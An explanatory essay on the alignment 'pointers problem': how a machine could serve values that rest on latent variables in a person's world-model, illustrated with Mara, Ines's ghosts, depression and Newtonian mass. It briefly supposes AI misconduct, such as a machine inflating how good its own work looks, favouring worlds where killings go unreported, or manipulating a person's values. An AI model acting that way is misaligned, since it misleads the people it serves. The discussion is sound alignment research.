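The formula is close to Hibbard's, which also averages utility over hidden states. But Hibbard's agent acts on its own model, whereas here the machine has to serve a person whose model differs from its own.

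The E stands for an expected value, and the mathematics of expected utility doesn't require that a person ever learn the actual value. Wentworth imagines paying someone to engrave our names on a plaque and send it out of the solar system on a spacecraft. If the engraver left our names off, we would be unhappy to learn of it, but we might never find out.

A network that included everyone Mara cares about would not fit in her head. Wentworth's solution is lazy evaluation, a technique from programming. A program can define the infinite list of square numbers with one short rule and compute each entry only when it is needed. Similarly, Mara can know what people are like in general and apply that knowledge to a particular stranger only when a question about him comes up. Her utility function can therefore depend on people she has never thought about.

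Let H be her brother's health and S the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai, and suppose that

U = u₁(H) + u₂(S).

As before, u₁ is 1 if her brother is well and 0 otherwise, and sending help raises the chance that he is well from 0.5 to 0.8. Nothing Mara can do affects the stranger. The gain from sending help is

E[U | do(help)] − E[U | do(nothing)] = (0.8 − 0.5) + (E[u₂(S)] − E[u₂(S)]) = 0.3.

The stranger's terms cancel, so Mara never has to compute u₂ or even know that he exists. In reality, her actions may have a tiny effect on him, but she can't predict it, so it doesn't affect her choice.

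Because of the cancellation, an observer also couldn't learn u₂ from her choices, even by recording all of them. If she wishes the stranger well, u₂(S) might equal S. If she is indifferent to him, it is 0, and if she wishes him ill, it might be −S. In each case the gain from sending help is 0.3, so she sends it.

Both results depend on U being a sum. If it were the product u₁(H) · u₂(S), with H and S independent, the gain would be 0.3 × E[u₂(S)], and Mara would need to know at least whether that average was positive. Wentworth's own example is also a sum, but people's values may not always split into separate terms that can be added.

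Mara's silence about the stranger does no harm while she acts alone. But suppose a machine acting for her could raise her brother's chance of recovery from 80 per cent to 100 per cent by diverting medicine from the stranger, which would lower S from 1 to 0. If u₂(S) = 0.5 × S, this would change her utility by 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so she would oppose it. A machine that has learned her values only from her past choices has no evidence that she gives S a weight of 0.5, and if it assumes the weight is zero, it will take the medicine. It could ask her first, and her answer would be useful. Wentworth accepts that people have some access to their own world-models, though he thinks this access is incomplete and not perfectly reliable.

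### How a machine could go wrong

Asking works less well when the question covers more than a person can take in. Wentworth imagines a machine that shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and has her rank the worlds. In one world, there is a genocide in a country that rarely makes the news. Unless the machine already treats genocide as important, few of its pictures will show it, and she will rank that world about as high as a similar one without the genocide. When a picture includes a news report about mass graves, she ranks that world low. The machine may infer that she wants to avoid such reports, and favour worlds where killings go unreported.

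In Lang and colleagues' deceptive inflation, a machine makes its own work look better than it is. The machine here maximises the person's estimate of her own utility, and that estimate is poor because the pictures leave so much out, even if the machine hides nothing deliberately. An ideal reasoner who knew how the machine picked its pictures could allow for the omissions, but still couldn't tell which world contained the genocide.

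The machine could instead describe its possible actions and let her rank them, much as Christiano suggested. It would then maximise E[u(X) | do(a)] as calculated in her model. This works only if she has enough time to trace the consequences, and her model is accurate and can represent the actions the machine proposes. A medieval farmer asked to rate a plan for genetic engineering would probably meet none of these conditions.

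Accuracy is hard to define here. We usually judge a model by how well it predicts observations, but that test, like de Blanc's, can't distinguish honest letters from skilled forgeries.

Replacing Mara's model with a better one creates a different problem. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, had warned that a machine that treats human values as a latent variable may make mistakes if its own model is wrong. Wentworth adds that the human's model may be wrong too, and designers can't choose it. Suppose the machine learns that the infants were swapped. If it plans with Mara's model, it has to treat the hospital records as a mistake. If it plans with its own, it has one variable for the man who writes to her and another for her parents' biological son, but none for "my brother".

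The dilemma is real, but it probably won't affect most of Mara's concepts. A machine that knows far more medicine than she does can still have a variable for the health of the man who writes to her, and predict that variable better than she can. It has difficulty only with concepts that its better model drops or divides differently. Wentworth's argument doesn't show how many of a person's values depend on such concepts.

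### Ontology mismatch and its neighbours

People discussing Wentworth's argument tend to confuse several problems, which Demski lists separately. He calls the difficulty over "my brother" the ontology mismatch problem. The table compares it with three others, using Mara's case.

| Problem | Mara's case | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Limited evaluation | She can't think through everything a plan would do to her brother | More time and thinking power |
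| Identifiability | Her choices fit both concern for the stranger and indifference to him | Evidence or assumptions that go beyond her choices |
| Manipulation | The machine persuades her to want only cheerful letters | A goal that gives the machine no credit for changing her values |
| Ontology mismatch | The machine's model has no variable for "my brother" | A way to translate between the models, or to do without a translation |

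The example of the hidden genocide mainly illustrates limited evaluation. A person with unlimited time and a complete description of each world would notice the killings without having to revise her concepts. The stranger in Mumbai illustrates identifiability. Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, has shown that this problem would remain even with complete data. Someone who pursues a goal competently behaves just like someone who has the opposite goal and always picks the worst means to it, and a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the second description. People can usually work out what others want, so they presumably rely on further assumptions, which designers might be able to give a machine.

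Ontology mismatch would remain even if all the other problems were solved. Suppose Mara has unlimited time to think, and the machine has a perfect copy of her utility function and isn't trying to influence her. The function takes the variable "my brother is well" as an input, so the machine still has to decide what in its own model determines that variable's value. Demski's example of a mismatch is depression, which people talk about as a single condition but which may turn out to be a cluster of symptoms that reinforce one another.

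De Blanc's agent had the same difficulty when it moved from an old model to a new one. Kosoy points this out in a review of Wentworth's post and regards the question as important but not very new. De Blanc's agent, though, has both models in full. A machine that serves Mara can observe only her behaviour and perhaps the workings of her brain, so it has to reconstruct her model before it can translate anything.

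### Hidden states in the brain

In Wentworth's model, a person attaches value to inferred variables rather than raw sensations. Neuroscientists have found something similar in animals' dopamine neurons. Many of these neurons respond to reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, count the resemblance among the most replicated findings in neuroscience, though they add that some dopamine neurons show quite different patterns. If the brain infers hidden states, the expected reward should be an average over them,

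V = Σ_s b(s) · V(s),

where b(s) is the animal's probability for state s and V(s) is the future reward it expects in that state.

Starkweather, Babayan and colleagues (2017), in *Dopamine reward prediction errors reflect hidden-state inference across time*, tested this with two tasks for mice. In both, water came 1.2 to 2.8 seconds after a smell, but in one task it always came and in the other it came 90 per cent of the time. The later the water arrived, the weaker the dopamine response to it was in the first task and the stronger it was in the second.

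Bayes' rule explains the difference. A mouse that is certain of water expects it more and more strongly as the remaining time runs out, so late water is hardly a surprise. In the uncertain task, a long wait is evidence that this trial is one of the empty ones. If water has a 90 per cent chance of coming and half of its chances to arrive have passed, the probability that it is still on its way is

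(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.82.

Once nine tenths of those chances have passed, the probability of water is about 0.47, so late water surprises the mouse. The mouse has smelled the same odour and waited the same time in both tasks, so its current sensations can't account for the difference.

Starkweather, Gershman and Uchida (2018), in *Medial prefrontal cortex shapes dopamine reward prediction errors under state uncertainty*, repeated the experiment while silencing many neurons in a region at the front of the brain. This eliminated the rising pattern in the uncertain task but not the falling pattern in the certain task, which suggests that the region gives the dopamine system information about which hidden state is likely, rather than only tracking time. The mice still licked in anticipation of water much as before, so the change in their dopamine signals had no obvious effect on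 their behaviour.

Varying the size of a reward, like varying its timing, can reveal whether an animal is making inferences. Babayan, Uchida and Gershman (2018), in *Belief state representation in the dopamine system*, gave 11 mice runs of five trials in which the same smell preceded either 1 microlitre of sugar water every time or 10 microlitres every time. Occasional runs used an amount in between. A mouse that had learned only the average, about 5.5, should find 4 microlitres disappointing and 8 better than expected. A mouse that infers which kind of run it is in should react the other way round, since 4 is a lot for a small run and 8 is a little for a big one. The dopamine response rose steadily with the amount on the first trial of these in-between runs, but not on the second. The mice then licked more in anticipation after the smaller in-between amounts and less after the larger ones,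 as they should if they were inferring the kind of run.

More recent experiments have let the mice choose. Qü, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning*, had mice pick one of two ports, only one of which gave water, and switched the good port from time to time without warning. Models that updated beliefs about the hidden state by Bayes' rule matched both the animals' choices and their dopamine release better than the alternatives. In a more complicated task, Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, found that a reward at one port lowered the dopamine response when a mouse was next sent to the other. The mice had apparently learned that when one port was good, the other was bad. But exciting or silencing dopamine neurons when a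 trial's outcome arrived didn't affect later choices. So the dopamine signal reflected what the mice had inferred, but the inference seems to have guided their choices without relying on that signal.

The evidence for explicit inference is indirect. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, trained artificial neural networks to predict reward in the water tasks, but not to estimate hidden states. The networks' prediction errors rose and fell in the same patterns as the dopamine responses. Their internal activity also came to carry much information about the hidden states, as Wentworth's argument requires. But the results show that a brain could produce these signals without explicitly applying Bayes' rule.

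The larger limitation for this question is that the hidden states in these experiments mattered to the mice only because they predicted water, which mice experience directly by tasting it. If Mara cared only about cheerful letters, she would still keep track of her brother's health, because it would help her predict the next letter. The experiments therefore support the claim that brains use latent variables to work out expected reward, but they don't show that anyone values those variables for their own sake.

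*The parieto-occipital cortex is a candidate neural substrate for the human ability to approximate Bayesian inference* (2024) reports brain activity that tracks how probable people judge a hidden state to be, separately from how much they stand to gain. This helps to show that people represent hidden states, but not that they care about them. A direct test would need someone who gives something up to change a hidden state that will never affect what she senses. People who leave money to charity in their wills seem to do this, although they may also enjoy thinking about the gift while they are alive.

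### Do people have a utility function to model?

One reader of Wentworth's post objected that real people have no unique set of true values, and no unique world-model either. The reader compared human values to fractions that approximate pi. The fraction 22/7 is easy to remember and 355/113 is more accurate, but no fraction equals pi. Similarly, we can describe a person's values simply or in detail, and which description is best depends on what we want it for. The reader thought this made the problem easier in one respect, because a machine would need only a reasonable model of Mara, not her one true utility function.

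Part of the objection is that people can't rank everything. Mara may have no settled preference between her brother being healthy but lonely and being ill but among friends. Her values are then a partial ordering, which we can represent with a set of utility functions instead of one. She prefers x to y only if every function in the set assigns x the higher number. But each function still depends on her brother's health and friendships, which are latent variables in her model, so giving up a complete ranking doesn't solve the pointers problem. The learned dispositions in Turner and Pope's shard theory don't solve it either, since a disposition to seek out a friend still depends on recognising someone as that friend.

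The rest of the objection is that what a physical system wants depends on how we choose to describe it, for instance as a collection of cells or as a person with plans. This is harder to answer. Wentworth's defenders can point to a robot whose designer programmed a utility function into it. An engineer could describe the robot's circuits in many ways and find a different "goal" in each, but "the function the designer wrote" still refers to one thing. The example shows that a system with many possible descriptions can have a definite utility function, but not that Mara has one, since nobody programmed one into her.

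The reply about partial orderings also assumes that all the functions in Mara's set take the same variables. Suppose she learned that the boy she grew up with had been swapped with another as an infant, and she couldn't decide which of the two counted as her brother. One function might then depend on the man who writes to her and another on the son who died. A machine acting for her would have to locate both, with no instruction about which mattered more.

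## What happens to a value when the thing valued does not exist?

If a hospital swapped two infants, Mara's phrase "my brother" could refer to either of two people. Her grandmother Ines cares most that the ghosts of her ancestors are happy, but the ghosts may not exist. She burns incense for them and leaves food at their graves, and merely believing that they were content wouldn't satisfy her.

Ines wants ghosts to be happy. If there are no ghosts, how good the world is for her depends on how we word her wish. If she wants every ghost to be happy, the world fully satisfies her wish, since it contains no unhappy ghosts. If she wants there to be happy ghosts, the world doesn't satisfy it at all. If she cares about ghosts' average happiness, the answer is undefined, because the average is zero divided by zero. While she believed in ghosts, she had no reason to choose between these wordings.

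### Three versions of the ghost problem

Demski thinks Wentworth's running example of ghosts confused some readers. In a follow-up to *The Pointers Problem*, Demski makes the example harder in stages.

The problem looks harmless as first stated. If there are no ghosts, none can be happy or sad, so Ines can stop worrying about them. The ghost term cancels out of all her decisions, as the term for the stranger in Mumbai did for Mara.

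Demski then supposes that nearly everyone Ines knows tries to please their ancestors, and that they use ghosts to explain why people should be honest, work hard and not murder their relatives. Losing her belief in ghosts would now threaten these values as well as the incense. But this need not be a problem for a machine that serves Ines, as long as her beliefs already include how she would update. She may say that she is honest because her ancestors are listening, but still be disposed to stay honest if she found out that they weren't. In that case, her utility function covers worlds without ghosts, even though her own account of it doesn't.

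In the last version, Ines would not know what to do with herself. She would eventually find something to believe and something to do, but she doesn't trust, from where she stands now, that those reactions would be good ones. Demski describes three ways it could go:

- She drops the explanations and keeps the values, so she still thinks lying is bad.
- She drops everything she used to explain by ghosts. She still enjoys physical pleasure, beauty and dancing, but no longer attaches much value to truth, life, family or diligence.
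- She tries to separate what she would have come to value anyway from what the belief in ghosts distorted.

A machine that could predict Ines perfectly could predict which of these would happen, but the prediction wouldn't settle whether to treat the result as her values or as damage. Demski considers this the core of the ontology mismatch problem.

Few people are likely to be in exactly this position. If Turner and Pope's shard theory is right, Ines's disposition to protect her grandchildren grew out of years of looking after children and would survive without the ghosts. That is believable for family feeling, but less so for duties she knows only from the tradition.

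### Depression as a cluster of symptoms

Demski's other example involves five symptoms that often occur together, such as low mood, poor sleep, tiredness, poor appetite and trouble concentrating. One model links every symptom directly to every other, which takes ten links. Another adds a latent variable, "depression", and links each symptom only to that, which takes five. Demski suggests that people prefer a model with a latent variable when it fits the data at least as well, has a shorter description, or runs faster.

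Despite these practical advantages, including the sixth variable also means assuming a further fact about the world, since two people could then have exactly the same five symptoms while only one of them is depressed. Many psychologists think there is no such fact, because the symptoms sustain one another. For example, bad sleep causes tiredness, and tiredness makes it hard to concentrate. Someone who wants her sister's depression to end may therefore value a variable that corresponds to no single thing.

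Demski imagines a machine that understands all the links but has no variable for depression, serving people who can't grasp the detailed picture. It could go wrong by convincing them that depression has been cured, or by adopting their cruder model. Wentworth suggests looking for the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski replies that there may be no good translation, in which case he would rather the machine failed gracefully than acted on the best of a bad lot. (His alternative is a standard for when a person should trust another's model of what she values.)

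The two examples differ in what remains after the correction. Nothing plays the part of the ghosts, whereas the sister still can't sleep.

### Four answers

| Answer | Ghosts | Depression | Facts it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the value lapse | Ines stops burning incense, and perhaps stops caring about honesty | Nobody has a reason to treat it | Whether the thing exists |
| Act as if the thing existed | She does what ghosts would want | A doctor treats a common cause that isn't there | What the person believes about the thing |
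| Follow the revision she would endorse on reflection | Whatever Ines would approve after careful thought | Probably relief of the symptoms | How she would reason, and which reasoning she trusts |
| Move the value to the nearest successor | Perhaps the memory of her ancestors | The cluster of symptoms | What the world contains, and what counts as near |

Once we know what Ines means by "ghost", letting the value lapse is the only answer that needs only facts about the world. It suits the harmless version of her case, but the value doesn't lapse completely while she has any doubt. If she is 99 per cent sure that there are no ghosts, their happiness still counts at a hundredth of its old weight. If she held that no amount of anything else could outweigh their happiness, even that hundredth would determine everything she did. Few people seem to have preferences like that, since religious people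 often break what they believe to be God's commands.

The same answer is plainly wrong for depression, but Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, has taken it seriously for human values in general. In 2012 he extended de Blanc's idea of an ontological crisis from machines to people. He imagined a robot built to collect spare change around the house. A prankster upgrades its world-model to particle physics, the inputs to its utility function no longer include coins, and the robot crashes. Dai thinks that people's utility functions, so far as they have them, also require inputs that physics doesn't include. Our everyday models treat the self, other people and inert matter as basic, and represent someone's pain as a label attached to that person.

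People can learn from physics that something they value doesn't exist and still function, because they never fully adopt the new ontology. They keep the old one and consult physics for limited purposes. Dai doubts that this could continue in a future where a person might have vast numbers of copies or merge with others into a group mind. Because evolution put our world-models together haphazardly, he allows that there may be no principled way to translate our values into a better ontology, in which case nihilism would be justified.

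Dai would probably not count Ines's case as severe. He says that someone who loses faith in God removes one kind of entity and keeps the rest of her ontology, and the same is true of ghosts. Depression is closer to what worries him, because the new model divides things differently instead of deleting one. But how bad a crisis is depends only partly on how far the new ontology is from the old one. Demski's last version is bad because so much of Ines's reasoning about right and wrong depended on the thing she deleted.

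Ines could keep that reasoning by acting as if there were ghosts. A believer who loses God can also ask what God would want if he existed, which is no stranger than taking a character in a novel as a role model. Ines would stay honest and hard-working, but she would also keep spending money on incense for ghosts that don't exist. Where the tradition doesn't cover what ghosts want, there would be no further fact for her to discover.

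The policy does worse with depression. A doctor who acts as if a single cause produced all five symptoms will prescribe a drug that would remove that cause and so relieve them all. In the real network, the drug may do nothing. The doctor could choose treatments by the true model and use the false one only to define the goal, but then he needs to know what counts as less depression in the true model, which was the original question.

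One answer is to follow the revision that Ines would endorse on reflection. This deals with her distrust directly because it doesn't treat her first reaction as final, but it also requires more facts about her than the other answers do. Two versions of Ines might hear the same arguments in a different order and end up with different values. Her standards of good reasoning may also involve the ghosts, for instance if she thinks a wise person consults her ancestors before changing her mind. Someone then has to decide whether the Ines who reflects still consults them. We also can't simply show her the result and let her veto it. The ancient Greeks might have recoiled from a future that placed little value on a glorious death in battle, and most of us think they would have been wrong to block it.

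### Rescuing the utility function

That Greek example comes from Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI alignment researcher, defends moving a value to its successor. He supposes that people valued warmth in the world, not only the feeling of it, and that scientists then discovered that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Yudkowsky recommends saying that the water is as warm as it ever was, and that valuable things can consist of parts, rather than despairing because the universe contains no fundamental heat. His default rule is that when X turns out to be composed of Y, we should feel about Y the way we felt about X.

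Yudkowsky presents this as advice, not as a requirement of logic. Someone who has stopped caring about warmth is consistent, and so is someone who now values disordered motion. A confused person who wants only to be consistent could therefore become either. Yudkowsky argues that it would be silly to demand that physics match our inborn picture of the world, and to value nothing when it doesn't.

The rule works well for depression, because a cluster of symptoms makes up depression roughly as woven threads make up a sock. It doesn't apply as stated to ghosts, because ghosts haven't turned out to be composed of anything. One reader of the article asked whether you should bring lemonade to someone who wants orange juice when you know there is none in the refrigerator. Offering Ines the nearest thing to a ghost seems much like bringing that person lemonade.

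Yudkowsky has a separate proposal for values that grew up around a factual mistake. Suppose people had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and had come to value the fluid. He says they should go back to how they felt about warmth before the theory and find what that feeling responds to, rather than start valuing electricity because it might be the nearest real thing to caloric. He gives the same advice to someone who believed that goodness is whatever God wants and then lost her faith. Ines could go back to her love for the grandparents she knew as a child, before anyone told her they were watching. She might then tend their graves and tell Mara stories about them, without leaving food.

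This result is attractive, but reaching it required facts about Ines's childhood. Arbital also leaves open how far back a person should go in a value's history. Christian belief that God created souls equal helped bring about opposition to slavery, so a policy of discarding every moral view with a factual mistake in its history might discard that opposition too. It could also discard Ines's honesty.

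Heat is an easy case, since particle motion matches it almost exactly. The blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) criticises discussions for usually picking examples where it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis. Yudkowsky himself mentions a harder case, in which people who had lumped together the heat of a fireplace and the heat of chilli peppers as one valuable "warmth" would have to decide whether both kept their value.

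### What words refer to

Philosophers of language have a similar problem about what words refer to. On the description theory, a name refers to whatever fits the descriptions that speakers associate with it. Saul Kripke argued in lectures in 1970 that reference usually depends on a causal chain. Someone names a thing, other people pick up the name, and each user refers to that thing even if most of what they believe about it is false. If Mara's parents chose her brother's name after they brought the wrong baby home, then on the causal theory it refers to the boy she grew up with. On the description theory, it can refer to the one who died, because he fits the description "my parents' biological son."

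Hilary Putnam (1973) extended the causal view to substances in *Meaning and Reference*. He imagined a Twin Earth just like ours, except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, a person here and her counterpart there could have had the same thoughts about what they both called "water" while referring to different liquids. If Putnam is right, a complete copy of Mara's world-model might not determine what her variables refer to. One would also need to know what her surroundings were like when she acquired those variables.

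Neither the description theory nor the causal theory of reference handles both ghosts and depression. Hao, in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, sums up the usual complaints that description theories can't explain how a term keeps its reference when the theory around it changes, and that causal theories let terms refer too easily and can't explain why some fail to refer. If "depression" means "the single cause of these symptoms", the word refers to nothing once psychologists reject the single cause. If "ghost" refers to whatever caused the reports of ghosts, it refers to dreams and draughts, so those are what Ines has been trying to make happy. Hao defends a combined theory, in which a term refers to whatever fits a causal description that survives the change of theory. This could handle both examples correctly if the description of depression doesn't require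 a single cause and the description of ghosts includes being dead people.

David Lewis argues in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* that such identifications can follow from the new theory together with the definitions of the old terms. Suppose "depression" means whatever state plays a certain role in people's lives, and the cluster turns out to play it. Then depression is the cluster, whether or not anyone finds it convenient to say so. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's view, which concerns what to value once the identification has been made. But if someone wanted her sister's depression to end, and the cluster is that depression, she needs a reason to stop caring about the cluster.

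However, people don't always value what their words refer to. If the liquid on Twin Earth quenches thirst, a thirsty traveller loses nothing by drinking it, though it isn't water. But a man who plays the role of Mara's brother perfectly would be no use to her. We can learn whether a person values a particular thing, or anything that serves the same purpose, only from facts about that person.

### A preference about mass

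Sometimes a word has too many successors. The classic example comes from Field (1973), in *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference*. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Hartry Field argued that "mass", as Newtonians used it, doesn't determinately refer to one quantity but partially refers to two. Relativity distinguishes the rest mass m of a body, which doesn't depend on its speed, from its relativistic mass,

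M = m / √(1 − v²/c²),

where v is the speed of the body and c is the speed of light. Newton's followers never had to choose. In a passage reproduced in *Meaning spaces*, Thomas Kuhn observes that Newtonian and Einsteinian mass can be measured in the same way only at low relative velocities. Physicists still argue about whether M deserves to be called mass at all. Petkov, in *On Relativistic Mass*, even disputes the standard translation of a letter in which Einstein discussed it.

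Suppose a Newtonian collector leaves instructions that his museum must take whichever of any two bodies on offer has more mass. The museum can already buy a one-kilogram ball sitting on a table. Three other balls then become available.

| Ball | Speed | Rest mass (kg) | Relativistic mass (kg) | Does the collector prefer the ball on the table? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the table | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | |
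| Slow | 300 metres per second | 0.90 | 0.90 | Yes |
| Fast and light | 0.6c | 0.50 | 0.625 | Yes |
| Fast and heavy | 0.6c | 0.90 | 1.125 | Unsettled |

For the slow ball, the two masses differ by less than a billionth of a gram. For the fast and light ball, they differ by a quarter, but the ball on the table still has more of both. Only the last ball is hard to compare with the one on the table, because it has less rest mass but more relativistic mass. The museum can count x as better than y if x is better on every reading of "mass". The set of utility functions that represented Mara's incomplete ranking worked the same way, although Mara hadn't made up her mind and the collector thought he had.

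Such cases also arise outside relativity. In a later paper, *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Field asks whether "heavier than" meant greater mass or greater weight before Newton distinguished them. At the Earth's surface, an object with more mass also has more weight. But two kilograms of iron on the Moon have more mass and less weight than one kilogram on Earth.

Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, holds that the definitions of theoretical terms are imprecise, but that this doesn't normally make their reference indeterminate. For people weighing flour, the word "mass" works as well as it ever did. The unsettled cases become important when someone has a reason to look for them. A machine instructed to increase the mass of a lump of iron could raise its relativistic mass by a quarter by accelerating it to 0.6c, without adding an atom. Explaining the instruction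 in older words wouldn't help much. Marc Lange notes in *The Most Famous Equation* that classical physics often characterises mass as "quantity of matter". When a tritium nucleus decays, a total of three protons and neutrons remains, but the products have slightly less total mass than the original nucleus. Anyone who wanted to preserve the quantity of matter would have to decide whether any had been lost.

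The same rule applies to the sister's depression. Two plausible successors are the number of symptoms she has now and the risk that they will come back. Suppose that without treatment she keeps all five symptoms and has a 90 per cent risk of relapse after any recovery. A drug would leave her with one symptom and a 70 per cent risk, and therapy would leave her with three symptoms and a 20 per cent risk. Either treatment is better than nothing on both measures, so a helper can recommend treatment without deciding what depression really is. But the wish that her depression should end doesn't determine whether the drug or the therapy is better, and neither would a complete map of the links between symptoms. De Blanc's maps between models would produce a number, but they select a successor by how well it preserves predictions. The sisters may care more about next month than about next year, or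 the reverse, so the helper has to ask them.

The rule cannot guide a choice about ghosts. The word has no readings, so burning incense and not burning it are each trivially better than the other on every reading. Partial reference can guide a choice only if the word could refer to at least one thing that exists. For Ines, a helper has to look at her beliefs, her childhood or what she would think on reflection, or else let the wish lapse.

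## How can utility stay defined while a person's picture of the world changes?

A wish about ghosts becomes hard to act on when a better theory contains no ghosts, as does a wish about mass when a better theory splits mass into two quantities. Two formal proposals state a person's utility in a form meant to survive changes in her picture of the world, so that theorists don't have to repair such wishes one at a time. Jeffrey–Bolker decision theory attaches utilities to propositions, so nobody needs a complete list of the ways the world could be. Vanessa Kosoy's model keeps the person's original concepts permanently and requires every new theory to come with an interpretation in terms of them.

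### Utilities for propositions

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey set out his theory in 1965, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved its main theorem soon afterwards. Jeffrey treated acts, states and consequences, which Savage had treated as different kinds of thing, all as propositions, meaning things that can be true or false. "He is well" and "I send help" are both propositions. Mara gives each proposition a probability, and gives each one she considers possible a desirability, which plays the part of utility.

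As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the desirability of a proposition is an average over the ways it could be true. If exactly one of p₁, p₂ and so on must hold whenever p does, then

Des(p) = P(p₁ | p) · Des(p₁) + P(p₂ | p) · Des(p₂) + …,

where P(p₁ | p) is the probability of p₁ given p. So no proposition is better than the best way it could be true, or worse than the worst.

Suppose "he is well" has a desirability of 10 for Mara. Then she reads that the police where he lives have been imprisoning foreigners. She starts to distinguish "well and free", which she gives 12, from "well but captive", which she gives 4. If q is the probability that he is free given that he is well, the old number fits the new ones only if

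12q + 4(1 − q) = 10,

which makes q equal to 0.75. If she thinks q is really 0.5, the average is 8, and she has to change something. She could lower "he is well" to 8, or decide that captivity isn't as bad as she thought. The averaging rule doesn't determine which.

Mara can always divide a proposition into more specific ones. Even if she runs out of interesting distinctions, she can divide "well and free" by whether a coin would land heads if someone tossed it. Bolker's theorem assumes that such a division is always possible. A utility function over worlds takes complete worlds as inputs, but Mara needs only the propositions she can think of. If a physicist tells her that people consist of quantum fields, she can add propositions about fields and keep the utility of "he is well" at 10.

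*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* counts it as another advantage that Jeffrey's framework leaves out whatever a person is certain can't happen. Mara therefore doesn't have to rank Savage's impossible acts, but leaving things out has a cost when she turns out to be wrong. Before she hears about the swapped infants, she gives no probability to the proposition that the man who writes to her is well but isn't her parents' son. Even if we gave this proposition some desirability x, the averaging rule would read

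10 = 1 × 10 + 0 × x,

which is true for every x. The rule ties new values to old ones when Mara divides something she already thought possible. It places no constraint on possibilities she had ruled out, and an ontological crisis often consists of discovering one of those.

Jeffrey's theory also separates beliefs from desires less sharply than Savage's. Suppose Mara is certain that her brother is well and wonders only whether he is free. Here are two descriptions of her.

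| | Probability that he is free | Desirability of "free" | Desirability of "captive" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First description | 0.75 | 12 | 4 | 10 |
| Second description | 0.6 | 15 | 2.5 | 10 |

The second description comes from multiplying the first description's probability for each proposition by 2 − Des/10 and dividing its desirability by the same factor. As long as no desirability reaches 20, this leaves her ranking of all propositions unchanged. Yet the descriptions can differ on which of two propositions is more likely. In the first, "he is free and the coin lands heads" (0.375) is more probable than "he is captive" (0.25), and in the second it is less probable (0.3 against 0.4). Even a complete list of Mara's preferences among propositions would not show which description is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two ways to remove the ambiguity. James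 Joyce adds conditions on which propositions a person considers more likely, and Richard Bradley adds preferences about "if … then" statements.

### Demski's case against reductive utility

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, recommends Jeffrey's theory over a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, a person's beliefs are about complete physical configurations of the universe, her preferences assign a number to each configuration, and a computer could calculate that number to any desired precision. Demski hadn't seen anyone defend the whole view in writing and admits he may be attacking a straw man, but he thinks many people assume much of it.

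One of Demski's objections is that if the inputs are configurations of quarks, the utility function itself has to contain a procedure that finds brothers, beauty and consciousness among the quarks. The argument from supervenience left out this procedure. Demski prefers to start from what the person can think about. The person infers both chairs and quarks from experience, so neither has to be more basic than the other in her beliefs or values.

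His other objection is that some simple preferences are not computable functions of worlds. Suppose you get 10 units of utility if you ever press a certain button and −10 if you never do. A program given the history of the world can look for the day you press it. If you never do, the program searches forever, because no finite stretch of history rules out a later press.

In Jeffrey's theory you need only a probability that you will ever press the button. Say you start with a probability of 1/4 for the first day, 1/8 for the second, 1/16 for the third and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never. After n days without a press, the probability that you will ever press it is

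1 / (1 + 2ⁿ).

This probability starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/9 after three days, so the expected utility falls from 0 to about −7.8. These numbers are easy to calculate, although no program can calculate the utility of every world.

Kosoy replied that this works only because the probabilities are convenient. In her counterexample, someone picks a computer program at random at the start, and the button goes down on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps. A computer can easily simulate any number of days by running the program, but it can't calculate the probability that the button ever goes down. That is the probability that a random program halts, known as Chaitin's constant, which is uncomputable, so expected utility is uncomputable too. She also doubts that anyone needs such preferences, since there may be no best policy for satisfying them.

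Demski doesn't think a person's probability of pressing the button "some day" has to equal the sum of her probabilities for each particular day, because she could never check infinitely many of them. This lets her settle on a number she can calculate, but it may be a bad guide. Demski concedes that if waiting has some benefit, an agent of the kind he favours could put off pressing the button forever while remaining confident that it will press it eventually, and its beliefs would be coherent the whole time. He wanted to allow as many coherent preferences as possible so as not to rule out any that people have. That aim is reasonable, but the button example alone doesn't show that people have uncomputable preferences.

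Kosoy agreed that the ontology problem is real but thought that Jeffrey's theory offered only a hint of a solution. A full solution would specify the language in which a person forms propositions and how observations change their desirabilities, and would include a proof that someone who follows the theory does well. Demski hopes to explain how observations change desirabilities using logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, but Kosoy was unconvinced. Mara's choice of what to revise when q turned out to be 0.5 and the unconstrained x are both examples of what Jeffrey's theory leaves unspecified.

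### One man under two names

The choice of language matters because a person can have different attitudes to the same fact when it is described differently. In *The objects of credence*, the philosopher Anna Mahtani adapts an example from Gottlob Frege. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both names for Venus, but someone who doesn't know this can be more confident that Hesperus is bright than that Phosphorus is. Mahtani concludes that our degrees of belief are about objects under particular names or descriptions, which she thinks has consequences for decision theory.

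Suppose Mara's brother has entered a clinic under the false name Tomas Lind. A nurse tells Mara that Lind may recover. Mara gives her brother's recovery a desirability of 10 and a stranger's 2, and she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Lind is her brother. "Lind recovers" is then worth

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8

to her, while "my brother recovers" is worth 10, although the two sentences describe the same event.

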